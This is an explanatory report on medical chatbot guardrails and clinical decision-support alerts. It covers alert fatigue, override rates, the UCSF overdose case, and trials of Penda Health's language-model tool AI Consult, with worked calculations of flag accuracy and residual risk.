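Real checks tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used a language model to check individual claims in medical answers against European heart guidelines. They ran it with four ways of retrieving the relevant guideline text. Of the claims flagged with only one, 26% were real errors. That rose to 56% for claims flagged with all four, which still left almost half of those flags false.

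### What the reviewer adds

If the guardrail sends its flags to a reviewer, a flag prevents harm only when the reviewer acts on it. Let h be the share of right flags that the reviewer heeds. The guardrail and the reviewer together stop a share sh of the dangerous outputs, so the share of all outputs that are dangerous and still get through is

residual risk = p(1 − sh)

With the weaker model, 3.8 dangerous replies per 1,000 get through if the reviewer acts on 90% of the correct flags, and 11 if the reviewer acts on half. Even if the reviewer acts on all of them, 2 still get through because the guardrail never flagged them.

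The share of dangerous replies stopped is s times h, so a more sensitive guardrail can let more of them through if its extra false alarms make reviewers less attentive. With a sensitivity of 99% and a reviewer who heeds half of the correct flags, about 10 dangerous replies per 1,000 get through, compared with about 7 when sensitivity is 70% and the reviewer heeds 90%.

A low PPV doesn't necessarily mean patients are in more danger. Even if the reviewer ignored every flag on the better model, 2 dangerous replies per 1,000 would get through, fewer than the 3.8 that get through with the weaker model and an attentive reviewer. But at five minutes per flag, a pharmacist spends about 2 hours 24 minutes finding each dangerous reply from the better model, compared with about 19 minutes for the weaker one.

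### Why people may heed fewer flags

Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore alarms if too few were real, even if the officer could investigate every one. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested this idea in four experiments with 256 participants, who played operators in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm indicated that a container might be faulty. In every group, it went off for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. Only the frequency of faults differed between groups, so the share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% to 90%.

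In the first experiment, participants couldn't check whether an alarm was real. When 10% of alarms were real, participants responded to about 16% of all alarms by the second half of the session. When 70% or more were real, they responded to almost all. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than 90% of alarms.

Ignoring the alarms was rational under those conditions, because participants lost as many points for a needless response as for a missed fault and couldn't tell real alarms from false ones. When fewer than half of the alarms are real, ignoring them all leads to the fewest wrong decisions. In medicine, a missed danger usually matters far more than an unnecessary check, so ignoring alarms would be much harder to defend.

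The second experiment let participants inspect the container before deciding, which took about eight seconds. The tendency to ignore alarms nearly disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time, but they got less of their other work done. Nearly doubling the time needed for a check had little effect, but adding another task did. In the group where 90% of alarms were false, the busier participants ignored most alarms.

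The participants were mainly students in short sessions, so the experiments can't show what happens after months of false alarms. Evidence from air traffic control suggests that experienced staff can remain attentive. *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system* (Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Nearly half of such warnings were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings weren't more likely to ignore real ones. Controllers can see the aircraft on radar and often act before the warning, so they are more like the participants who could check.

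A chatbot's reviewers will probably heed more of the right flags if they can see the patient's question, the full reply and the facts behind the flag, and have time to read them. A pharmacist who sees only "major interaction" has little to judge the flag by except how often past flags were right. Counting overrides doesn't measure h, because h covers only right flags, while overrides can include wrong ones. For example, *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one hospital overrode 88.2% of very severe interaction alerts, but pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

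### When blocking pays

An automatic block doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention, but every wrong flag then withholds a good reply. The test for hard stops applies here too, with the PPV as the share of stopped cases in which the danger is real. If H is the average harm that a right block avoids and C the average cost of a wrong one, blocking does more good than harm when

H / C > (1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − p)(1 − c) / ps

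The right-hand side is the number of wrong flags for each right one. For blocking to do more good than harm with the weaker model, a right block must prevent more than 2.7 times as much harm as a wrong block causes. With the better model, it must prevent more than about 28 times as much.

The warfarin rule could pass even the stricter test, because a serious bleed is far worse than having to ask a pharmacist about painkillers, especially if the replacement message explains the danger. A rule that sometimes withholds advice to go to hospital might fail both tests, because one wrong block could do as much harm as a correct one prevents.

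Operators should apply the test to each rule separately, because a bad rule can pass when its flags are counted together with a good rule's. Suppose one rule produces 10 right and 5 wrong flags, while another produces 8 right and 44 wrong. Together they make up the weaker model's 18 right and 49 wrong flags. If a right block avoids four times the harm that a wrong one causes, the two rules pass together, but the second fails on its own, so the operator should stop using it to block replies.

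The test also helps in choosing how strict a guardrail should be. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, OpenAI's moderation tool blocked 46% of high-risk queries and 2 of the 1,000 harmless ones. Llama Guard caught more than twice as many high-risk queries but blocked 74 harmless ones. If 2% of a service's queries were high-risk, switching from OpenAI's tool to Llama Guard would add about 7 wrong blocks for every extra right one. At 0.2%, it would add about 68. A developer might therefore reasonably choose Llama Guard for a service with many high-risk queries and OpenAI's tool for a service with few.

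Repairing replies can also do harm when the flag is wrong. In Masimov and colleagues' system, a language model rewrote the claims the checker flagged. It corrected 38 of the 59 distinct claims that were real errors, but made 15 of the 101 wrongly flagged claims false. At those rates, repairing every flagged reply in the example would fix about 12 dangerous replies per 1,000 from the weaker model and introduce errors into about 7 good ones. With the better model, it would fix about 1 and still introduce errors into about 7. Those errors may be minor, so these counts don't measure harm, but they suggest that a repair loop that improves one model's replies could make a better model's replies worse overall.

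### Which assumptions matter

The guardrail's sensitivity could easily fall when the model improves, though the example assumes it stays the same. A better model may stop recommending forbidden drug pairs, which rules catch well, but still make subtler mistakes. About two-thirds of the real errors that Masimov and colleagues confirmed were wrong numerical thresholds or recommendations stated too strongly, too weakly or with faulty logic. If the better model's remaining errors were mostly of this kind and sensitivity dropped to 45%, only 1.8% of flags would be right. Specificity could also improve, for example if the model mentioned risky drugs less often, and there would then be fewer wrong flags.

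The formulas also treat every dangerous reply as equally harmful. A reviewer who heeds half of the correct flags prevents much more than half of the harm that flags could prevent if those are always the most serious ones, but not if they are chosen at random.

The base rate and the sensitivity are the hardest quantities to measure because both depend on errors that nobody flagged. Masimov and colleagues had a doctor review 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. They estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 out of 14,274. The checker had caught 284 real errors, so it probably missed more than it caught. But the estimate is rough, and within its margin of error the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 23% to 75%.

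Rarer errors need much larger samples. With the better model, only about one unflagged reply in 4,700 is dangerous, so a review of 1,000 unflagged replies would most likely find none. An operator can estimate sensitivity with a smaller sample by testing the guardrail on replies with planted errors, but the estimate will be too high if those errors are easier to catch than the model's own.

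## How clinicians respond to rule-based medication alerts

Hospital ordering systems have logged clinicians' responses to medication alerts for more than twenty years. If a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin and dismisses the pop-up, the log records an override. It usually doesn't show whether the doctor read the warning, had a good reason to go ahead, or later checked the patient for bleeding. Researchers have had to use patients' charts, interviews and experiments to find that out.

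### How often clinicians override alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8%, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

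The 46.2% at the bottom of the first range is probably too low for the main kinds of alert. It comes from a three-year study at a large teaching hospital. Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* reports that clinicians in that study overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The 46.2% figure may also include other alerts, such as suggestions to switch to a drug the hospital stocks.

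Individual studies show how much the override rate depends on the setting and the kind of alert. HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* covers outpatient practices. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) counted drug interaction alerts at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

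| Setting and period | Kind of alert | Alerts | Overridden | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US outpatient practices, 2009–2011 | All medication alerts | 157,483 | 52.6% | HealthExec |
| US teaching hospital and 36 practices, 2009–2011 | Allergy | 158,023 | 81.1% | Légat and colleagues |
| Saudi hospital, 2020 | Interaction | 7,098 | 92.3% | Alanazi and colleagues |
| Alabama hospital, 2023 | Allergy | 101,492 | 98.9% | Masud and colleagues |

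HarmoniMD, a company that sells hospital software, cites a 2025 analysis of 196,225 alerts at an academic medical centre in 2023, in which clinicians overrode 93.5% of all alerts and 98.9% of allergy alerts. The allergy rate and the year match the Alabama data. If the two sets of figures describe the same alerts, allergy alerts made up just over half of the total, and clinicians overrode about 88% of the rest. At hospitals using record software from Epic, a large American supplier, the median override rate for interruptive inpatient medication warnings was similar, at 87% in May 2023.

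Override rates for allergy alerts have risen over time. Légat and colleagues cite a study of two large academic centres where the rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, which means the share of alerts that clinicians accepted fell by about a quarter. In a smaller study, clinicians overrode 72 of 105 alerts (68.6%) in 2001 and 341 of 420 (81.2%) in 2006. Clinicians may have grown tired of the warnings, or the warnings may have become less accurate as old allergy entries piled up in patients' records, but the rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

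### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate counts both justified and unjustified overrides. A doctor is probably right to override an allergy alert for codeine if the patient's only reaction to morphine was nausea, but probably wrong to override a warning that the patient's kidneys can't clear the ordered dose.

To tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones, researchers read a sample of charts and judge each override against written criteria. Poly and colleagues list the results for outpatient practices in 2009–2011. The last column below is the share of alerts overridden multiplied by the share of those overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

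| Kind of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts inappropriately overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but inappropriate overrides were about eleven times as common for the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates might switch off both, although the allergy alerts should fire less often and clinicians should take the kidney alerts more seriously.

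Masud and colleagues cite evidence that inappropriately overriding an alert makes an adverse drug event about six times as likely, though not every such override injures the patient. Accepting an alert can also do harm, as the delayed treatments in the Philadelphia trial showed.

### Why estimates of inappropriate overrides differ

According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, the share of overrides of drug interaction alerts that researchers judged inappropriate ranges from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. They don't explain this range in their abstract, but much of it probably comes from how each study defined "inappropriate".

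Reviewers can disagree about whether the same alert override was appropriate because they apply different standards, each of them defensible. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, overrides the alert, and selects "will monitor". One reviewer might call the override appropriate because monitoring is an acceptable plan. Another might call it inappropriate after finding no clotting test in the following days. A third might ask whether a pharmacist reviewing the order would have changed it.

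The lowest estimate, 3.2%, may come from the third kind of standard. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* also reports that pharmacists recommended a change after 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Pharmacists may decide against recommending a change for many reasons, including that the patient is about to stop the drug anyway, so this standard tends to produce low numbers.

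The share of overrides judged appropriate also varies by alert type and ward. Poly and colleagues include two intensive-care studies by the same lead researcher, one from 2009–2011 and one from 2016–2017. Reviewers judged 27% of kidney-alert overrides appropriate in the first study and 87.5% in the second. For interaction alerts, the figures were 84% and 82%. Another intensive-care study found no appropriate overrides of interaction alerts.

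Reviewers within a study usually agree with each other. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so trained people can apply one set of criteria consistently. But the criteria in different studies aren't necessarily equivalent, so a single average of all the estimates would mean very little.

### What "will monitor" reveals

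Many systems ask clinicians why they are overriding an alert. At the Saudi hospital, clinicians chose "will monitor as recommended" for 33.0% of overrides, "will adjust the dose as recommended" for 27.1%, and "the patient has already tolerated the combination" for 25.7%. They selected no reason for 13.0%.

The two most common reasons doctors give for overriding an alert are that they will monitor the patient or adjust the dose, as the alert advises. For many drug interactions, the right response is to prescribe both drugs and order a blood test, but the software counts this as an override because the prescription goes through. Assuming every doctor who promised to monitor or adjust the dose did so, clinicians followed the alert's advice in about 63% of cases, although the recorded acceptance rate was under 8%.

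The reason a clinician records for overriding an alert may not be the real one. Doctors in Alabama told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect an alert to be false and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. The most common choice there was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review (DUR) alerts in an ambulatory pharmacy* examined 93,010 alerts that 73 pharmacists overrode in the last three months of 2024, an average of nearly 1,300 each. The pharmacists marked 89.4% of them "Clinician Reviewed", which doesn't explain the override.

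Other clinicians do seem to read the alert and answer honestly. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a prompt to prescribe for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, most often saying they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, which are sensible steps before starting a drug. When doctors accepted the suggested order, they signed it only about a third of the time, so a recorded acceptance can be as misleading as a recorded override.

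*Design Principles Developed through User-Centered and Socio-Technical Methods Improve Clinician Satisfaction* (2020) found a similar mismatch in a simulation of alerts about patients' genes and their medicines. Clinicians using the original alert design acted against their own response to the alert in 27 of 109 scenarios. For example, a clinician might accept the advice to change a drug and then order the original drug. With a redesigned alert, this happened in none of 110 scenarios. Some of the overrides and acceptances in hospital logs may therefore result from confusion about what the buttons do.

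A hospital can check the override reason "will monitor" against the patient's record, but not a reason such as "benefit outweighs risk." If the patient takes warfarin, for example, the record will show whether anyone ordered a clotting test.

### Three explanations of alert fatigue

Légat and colleagues quote a definition of alert fatigue as a doctor's declining response to one type of alert after repeated exposure to it. This definition assumes desensitisation, in which people stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. Others blame overload, in which clinicians face more alerts than they can think about. Alternatively, clinicians may be responding reasonably to warnings that are rarely worth acting on, as Manzey's participants did when they ignored alarms because most were false.

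If desensitisation were the main cause, clinicians' response to a new alert should start high and fall over the following months, as it did with the near-hard stop in Philadelphia. The best-known study of the question, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017), analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to drug alerts and care reminders from 2010 to 2013. It found no pattern of decline in response to newly introduced reminders.

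The results fit overload better, though only in part. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received in the same visit. But clinicians with more patients and more visits were no less likely to accept alerts, so a heavy workload alone did not explain the overrides. Acceptance of reminders also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that were repeats for the same patient within a year. Repeats add to the number of alerts but give clinicians little new information, so this finding is consistent with both overload and a reasonable decision to ignore uninformative alerts.

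Some people have a version of the CYP2C9 gene that makes them break down ibuprofen and similar painkillers slowly, which raises their risk of side effects. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 gene-based alerts for such patients from 2020 to 2024. Clinicians accepted 63% of the alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66%, with no sign of decline.

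Acceptance also depended on the patient. Clinicians accepted 70% of alerts for patients who break the drugs down most slowly and 61% for those with a milder form of the problem. They accepted 40% of alerts when the patient had already taken one of these painkillers and, judging by the counts, about 96% when the patient had not. Earlier use is some evidence that a patient can tolerate the drug, so clinicians seem to have been using their judgment, but they may instead have been reluctant to change an existing prescription. Acceptance also ranged from 96% in emergency care to 43% in rheumatology, where many patients take painkillers for years.

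In Alabama, by contrast, clinicians overrode 98.5% of allergy alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. The rate was 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. These rates should have differed more if clinicians had weighed each warning. Masud and colleagues accept that clinicians may have been dismissing most alerts automatically. That possibility weakens the argument that an allergy alert must be useless if nearly everyone overrides it.

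These findings suggest that the usefulness of alerts affects how clinicians respond more than the passage of time does. Clinicians can keep responding to occasional alerts that contain useful information about the patient. When nearly every alert is false, dismissing them is reasonable at first, but it becomes a dangerous habit because clinicians then dismiss a warning about anaphylaxis as readily as one about a mild itch.

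Interviews support the idea that "alert fatigue" refers to several different things. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some described failing to notice alerts, some judging them by mental shortcuts, and others working hard to understand them. The first two responses risk missing a danger, while the third mostly takes time and causes frustration. The doctors often complained about timing. An alert that appears when a doctor opens a chart for another reason is easy to dismiss, even if it would have been welcome five minutes later.

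### Measuring fatigue

Most research uses the override rate as a proxy for alert fatigue, although the same rate can result from tired clinicians or bad rules. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

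Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. An appropriate response can be an acceptance or a justified override. Suppose that 20 of every 100 alerts matter, and that clinicians at first heed 18 of those and override all the others. Their override rate is 82%, and 98 of their responses are appropriate. A year later they heed only 10 of the 20. The override rate has risen modestly, to 90%, but they now override 10 important alerts instead of 2. The proposed measure would detect this change because it requires someone to judge whether the responses are appropriate.

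The proposal requires someone to read charts every few months, and a hospital whose alerts have been running for ten years has no baseline from before the fatigue set in. A fall in appropriate responses could also come from new staff or a confusing redesign. Newton and colleagues recommend also asking clinicians about their experience, since fatigue is partly a state of mind. Their answers would help distinguish clinicians who never saw an alert from those who read it and misjudged it.

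### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish two ways people respond to a warning system, compliance and reliance, and either can go wrong. Compliance is acting when the system raises a flag, as when a doctor cancels an ibuprofen order after an alert. Reliance is taking the absence of a flag to mean that all is well. For example, a doctor might order a drug without looking up its interactions because she assumes the software would have warned her of any.

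False alarms should mainly reduce compliance (acting when an alarm sounds), and missed dangers should mainly reduce reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't). Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who did a simulated vehicle tracking task while an automated aid monitored for system failures. An aid that missed failures seemed to reduce only reliance. One that raised many false alarms reduced both and hurt performance more. People who had lost faith in the alarms apparently also trusted the quiet periods less.

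Distrusting the software doesn't necessarily make doctors check more, because they can dismiss the alerts they see and still count on it to catch a serious mistake. One junior doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues said the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them, and so nobody felt fatigued. But in *Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues (2017) had 120 senior medical students prescribe in a simulated system, and the students missed more prescribing errors when the software failed to flag them than when they had no alerts at all. They also often accepted false alerts.

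Hospital logs can measure whether clinicians follow alerts (compliance) but not whether they depend on alerts to catch problems (reliance), because nothing is recorded when no alert fires. Reliance matters when a rule breaks, as in Boston, where an amiodarone rule failed to issue thousands of alerts over three years. The missing alerts made a difference only when a doctor was relying on them to order a thyroid test. Similarly, a service in which a pharmacist reviews a chatbot's flagged replies relies on the guardrail for all the rest, however carefully the pharmacist reads the flagged ones.

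### The overdose at UCSF

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a July 2013 case there in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). It shows poor compliance and misplaced reliance in a single order. A 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease took one double-strength tablet of the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole twice a day. Each tablet contains 160 mg of trimethoprim, the ingredient used to calculate doses.

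Because the boy weighed 38.6 kg, below the hospital's 40 kg threshold, the doctor had to order the dose by weight. The calculation gave 193 mg, which didn't match any tablet, so a pharmacist asked the doctor to enter the order again as 160 mg. The doctor typed "160", but the unit on the screen was still milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied 160 by 38.6 and produced an order for more than 6,000 mg, or 38½ tablets.

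At UCSF, a doctor dismissed an alert about a dose some 39 times too high, and the pharmacist who approved the order dismissed another. The warning looked much like one for a dose slightly over the limit. At the time, UCSF's pharmacists were getting pop-ups on nearly half of about 350,000 medication orders a month, and doctors were getting about 17,000 alerts.

A robot packed the tablets. The nurse thought the number of tablets was strange, but was reassured when the barcode scan confirmed that it matched the order. The scan checked only that the right patient was getting what the doctor had ordered, so it could not detect a mistake in the order itself. The boy took all the tablets. Hours later he had a major seizure and briefly stopped breathing, but he survived.

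Alert fatigue only partly explains the overdose, because several other things went wrong before and after the alerts. The unit setting made it easy to enter the wrong dose, and the doctor did so while correcting a small discrepancy at the pharmacist's request. The rule did detect the overdose, and the alerts reached two trained people, but they had learned from thousands of other alerts that such messages seldom mattered.

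### Reducing and tailoring alerts

The obvious remedy is to remove the alerts that seldom matter. This lowers the override rate even if clinicians respond to the remaining alerts as they did before, so a hospital can easily mistake the drop for an improvement in their responses. In the earlier example, the tired clinicians overrode 90 of 100 alerts and missed 10 that mattered. If the hospital removes 40 of the irrelevant ones, they will override 50 of 60, or 83%, and still miss the same 10. A better test is whether clinicians respond better to the important alerts that remain.

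When an American health system replaced its outpatient clinics' in-house record software with a commercial product, interruptive drug interaction alerts increased sixfold. Acceptance of moderately severe alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, although the old software had used a hard stop that clinicians could not override. The organisation then switched off the least severe alerts, which halved the total number, and acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%.

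This improvement is real but small. Clinicians had half as many interruptions and still overrode about seven of every eight of the most severe alerts. They may have needed more time to lose the habit of overriding alerts, or the alerts graded as most severe may often have been wrong for the patient. Cutting the number of alerts saved a great deal of time but did little to restore clinicians' attention. The time saved is worthwhile by itself if the alerts removed were of little use.

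Clinicians might accept more alerts if the alerts depended on the patient. They accepted 63% of the gene-based painkiller alerts, compared with roughly 20% of interaction alerts in general. The two rates are not closely comparable, because the gene alerts were rare, came from one setting and concerned drugs that usually have substitutes. It is less clear that redesigning the message helps. In the 2020 simulation, clinicians ordered the expected medicine in 76.4% of scenarios with the new design and 66.1% with the old, a difference that could be due to chance.

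Changing a pop-up into a passive notice is a milder option than removing it. *Allergy alerting and overrides for opioid analogues across two health systems* examined 700,493 allergy alerts for opioids, of which clinicians overrode 71.8%. Nearly three-quarters of the overridden alerts concerned reactions of low or medium severity. The researchers used the severity and type of reaction to recommend which alerts should keep interrupting clinicians and which could become passive notices. They worked from past records, so the study doesn't show how these changes would affect patients. The University of Iowa made this kind of change to an ineffective pop-up about medications on hold and saw no significant effect on clinical outcomes.

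Hospitals can't always make the changes that research supports. Colicchio, El Halta and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges to reduce alert burden using current decision support infrastructure*, tried to suppress allergy alerts for drugs that patients had already tolerated, using two commercial record systems. A technical standard for connecting outside software let them add new alerts but not suppress the supplier's own. They also couldn't adjust the purchased rules using the patient's history. They could have marked old allergy entries as inactive, but they considered it impractical to write and maintain a separate rule for every drug ingredient. A chatbot developer who writes the guardrail's code can add an exception in a few lines, but one who buys a rule base should find out beforehand whether the contract and the software allow it.

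## How clinicians respond to flags from language models

In the newest studies of flags in clinical work, a language model checks a clinician's decisions. In a guardrail around a chatbot, fixed rules check the model, so these studies can't show how well such rules perform. They do show how trained people respond to flags that are based on the whole case and come with reasons. Ideally, a pharmacist reviewing a chatbot's replies would get flags like these.

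Much of the evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of its patients. Penda first tried fixed rules, adding decision trees for some common conditions to its record system in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was also running other quality programmes. The trees were too narrow for the variety of patients the officers saw, so Penda built AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

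### Green, yellow and red

Officers had to click a button to consult the first version, and often didn't. Since January 2025, AI Consult has run automatically. Each time an officer finishes a field in the record (such as the diagnosis or medications) and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
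- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up.

The officer must acknowledge a red flag before continuing, but can dismiss it without changing anything. The prompt defines each colour and gives examples, somewhat like a rule base, but the model determines whether a case meets the definition.

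Early versions produced too many red flags. In testing, the model returned red whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. The requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required far more documentation than officers normally did, so Penda relaxed the threshold. The software around the model also caused repeated red flags. When an officer acknowledged a flag while typing in the next field, the software treated the click as leaving that field and sent the unfinished notes to the model, which returned another red flag. Officers could get stuck in a cycle of pop-ups. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

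A fixed rule could have failed in any of these ways, because the problems were in the threshold, the trigger and the fit with local practice. Penda found the pop-up cycle before launch because its staff tested the tool extensively, but it found the blood-pressure flags only after officers had started using the tool with patients.

### What officers did with red flags

Korom and colleagues studied the launch in 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the flags they would have seen. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579, so somebody probably swapped two digits.

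In the first month, the flags changed very little. The researchers counted a visit as "left in red" if the model's last verdict on any part of it was red. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups were left in red, although only one group could see the flags. Some officers may never have seen them, because the software was slow and didn't always display red flags. Others saw them but didn't realise how serious they were meant to be.

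Penda fixed the software and began an intensive campaign in which respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, and managers told each officer how often they left visits in red and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

Officers also triggered fewer red flags as the study went on. The share of visits in which the model's first verdict on any part was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned what to write to avoid a red flag. By the end, officers with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. The flag colours don't show whether an officer who records the vital signs to avoid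 a pop-up is giving better care or only writing more down.

Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the notes and, for visits after the first month, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool than without it. Treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could also be due to chance.

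The officers' response to flags improved with time, the opposite of the usual pattern in alert fatigue. But Penda coached the officers and improved the software during the same weeks, so the study can't show what would have happened with the flags alone. The officers who were best at resolving red flags went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, while the worst performers slipped back towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that this group had stopped engaging with the tool.

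### Were the colours informative?

Korom and colleagues compared the model's final colour for each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings. The table gives the share of visits in which physicians found an error.

| Part of the visit | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
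| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Errors in diagnosis and treatment were about twice as common in visits flagged red as in those left green, so these red flags deserved attention. The colours for investigations did not help officers identify errors. Physicians found an error in a third of the treatment plans with a green tick (last column). The physicians applied a demanding standard, and pairs who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. Even so, an officer who relied on the green tick alone would have missed many of the errors they found.

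Staff at Penda filed seven safety reports about patients in the tool group. In three of these cases, the model had raised red or yellow flags that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if someone had acted on them. One of these patients, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, died after the model had returned several red flags recommending oxygen and a new check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because this happened early in the first month, before the software recorded acknowledgements. In another three cases, the model didn't suggest a safer alternative. One of those patients received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy.

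The comparison group had five reports, including one about the death of a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software, running silently, had logged several red flags about the heart and lungs in that case. In both groups, the model detected dangers that the officers missed.

### The randomised trial

Four days after the quality study ended, a mostly different research team began a trial with patients' health as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main analysis covers 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned each patient 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group the patient was in. A panel of family physicians then decided which patients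 had a treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or coming to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the tool group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a slight harm.

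The raw and adjusted results probably point in different directions because the two groups' patients came from different clinics. The researchers assigned officers, not patients, and officers see different numbers of patients in different places. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the tool group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If failures are more common at some clinics for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as sicker patients, a group with more patients from those clinics will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

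| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 18 of 600 (3.0%) | 12 of 300 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 7 of 700 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the total is higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it attended the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for the clinic corrects for this by comparing patients at the same clinic. Adjusting for the officer could matter too, since a few busy officers with many failures can dominate a raw count. Agweyu and colleagues don't comment on the reversal, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

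The adjusted result is the better estimate and the one the researchers had planned to use, but it doesn't establish a benefit. It is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they aren't 14 separate confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. Hospital admissions and deaths were too rare to compare, with 14 patients affected in the tool group and 17 in the control group. Detecting a modest difference in those would take more than 100,000 patients.

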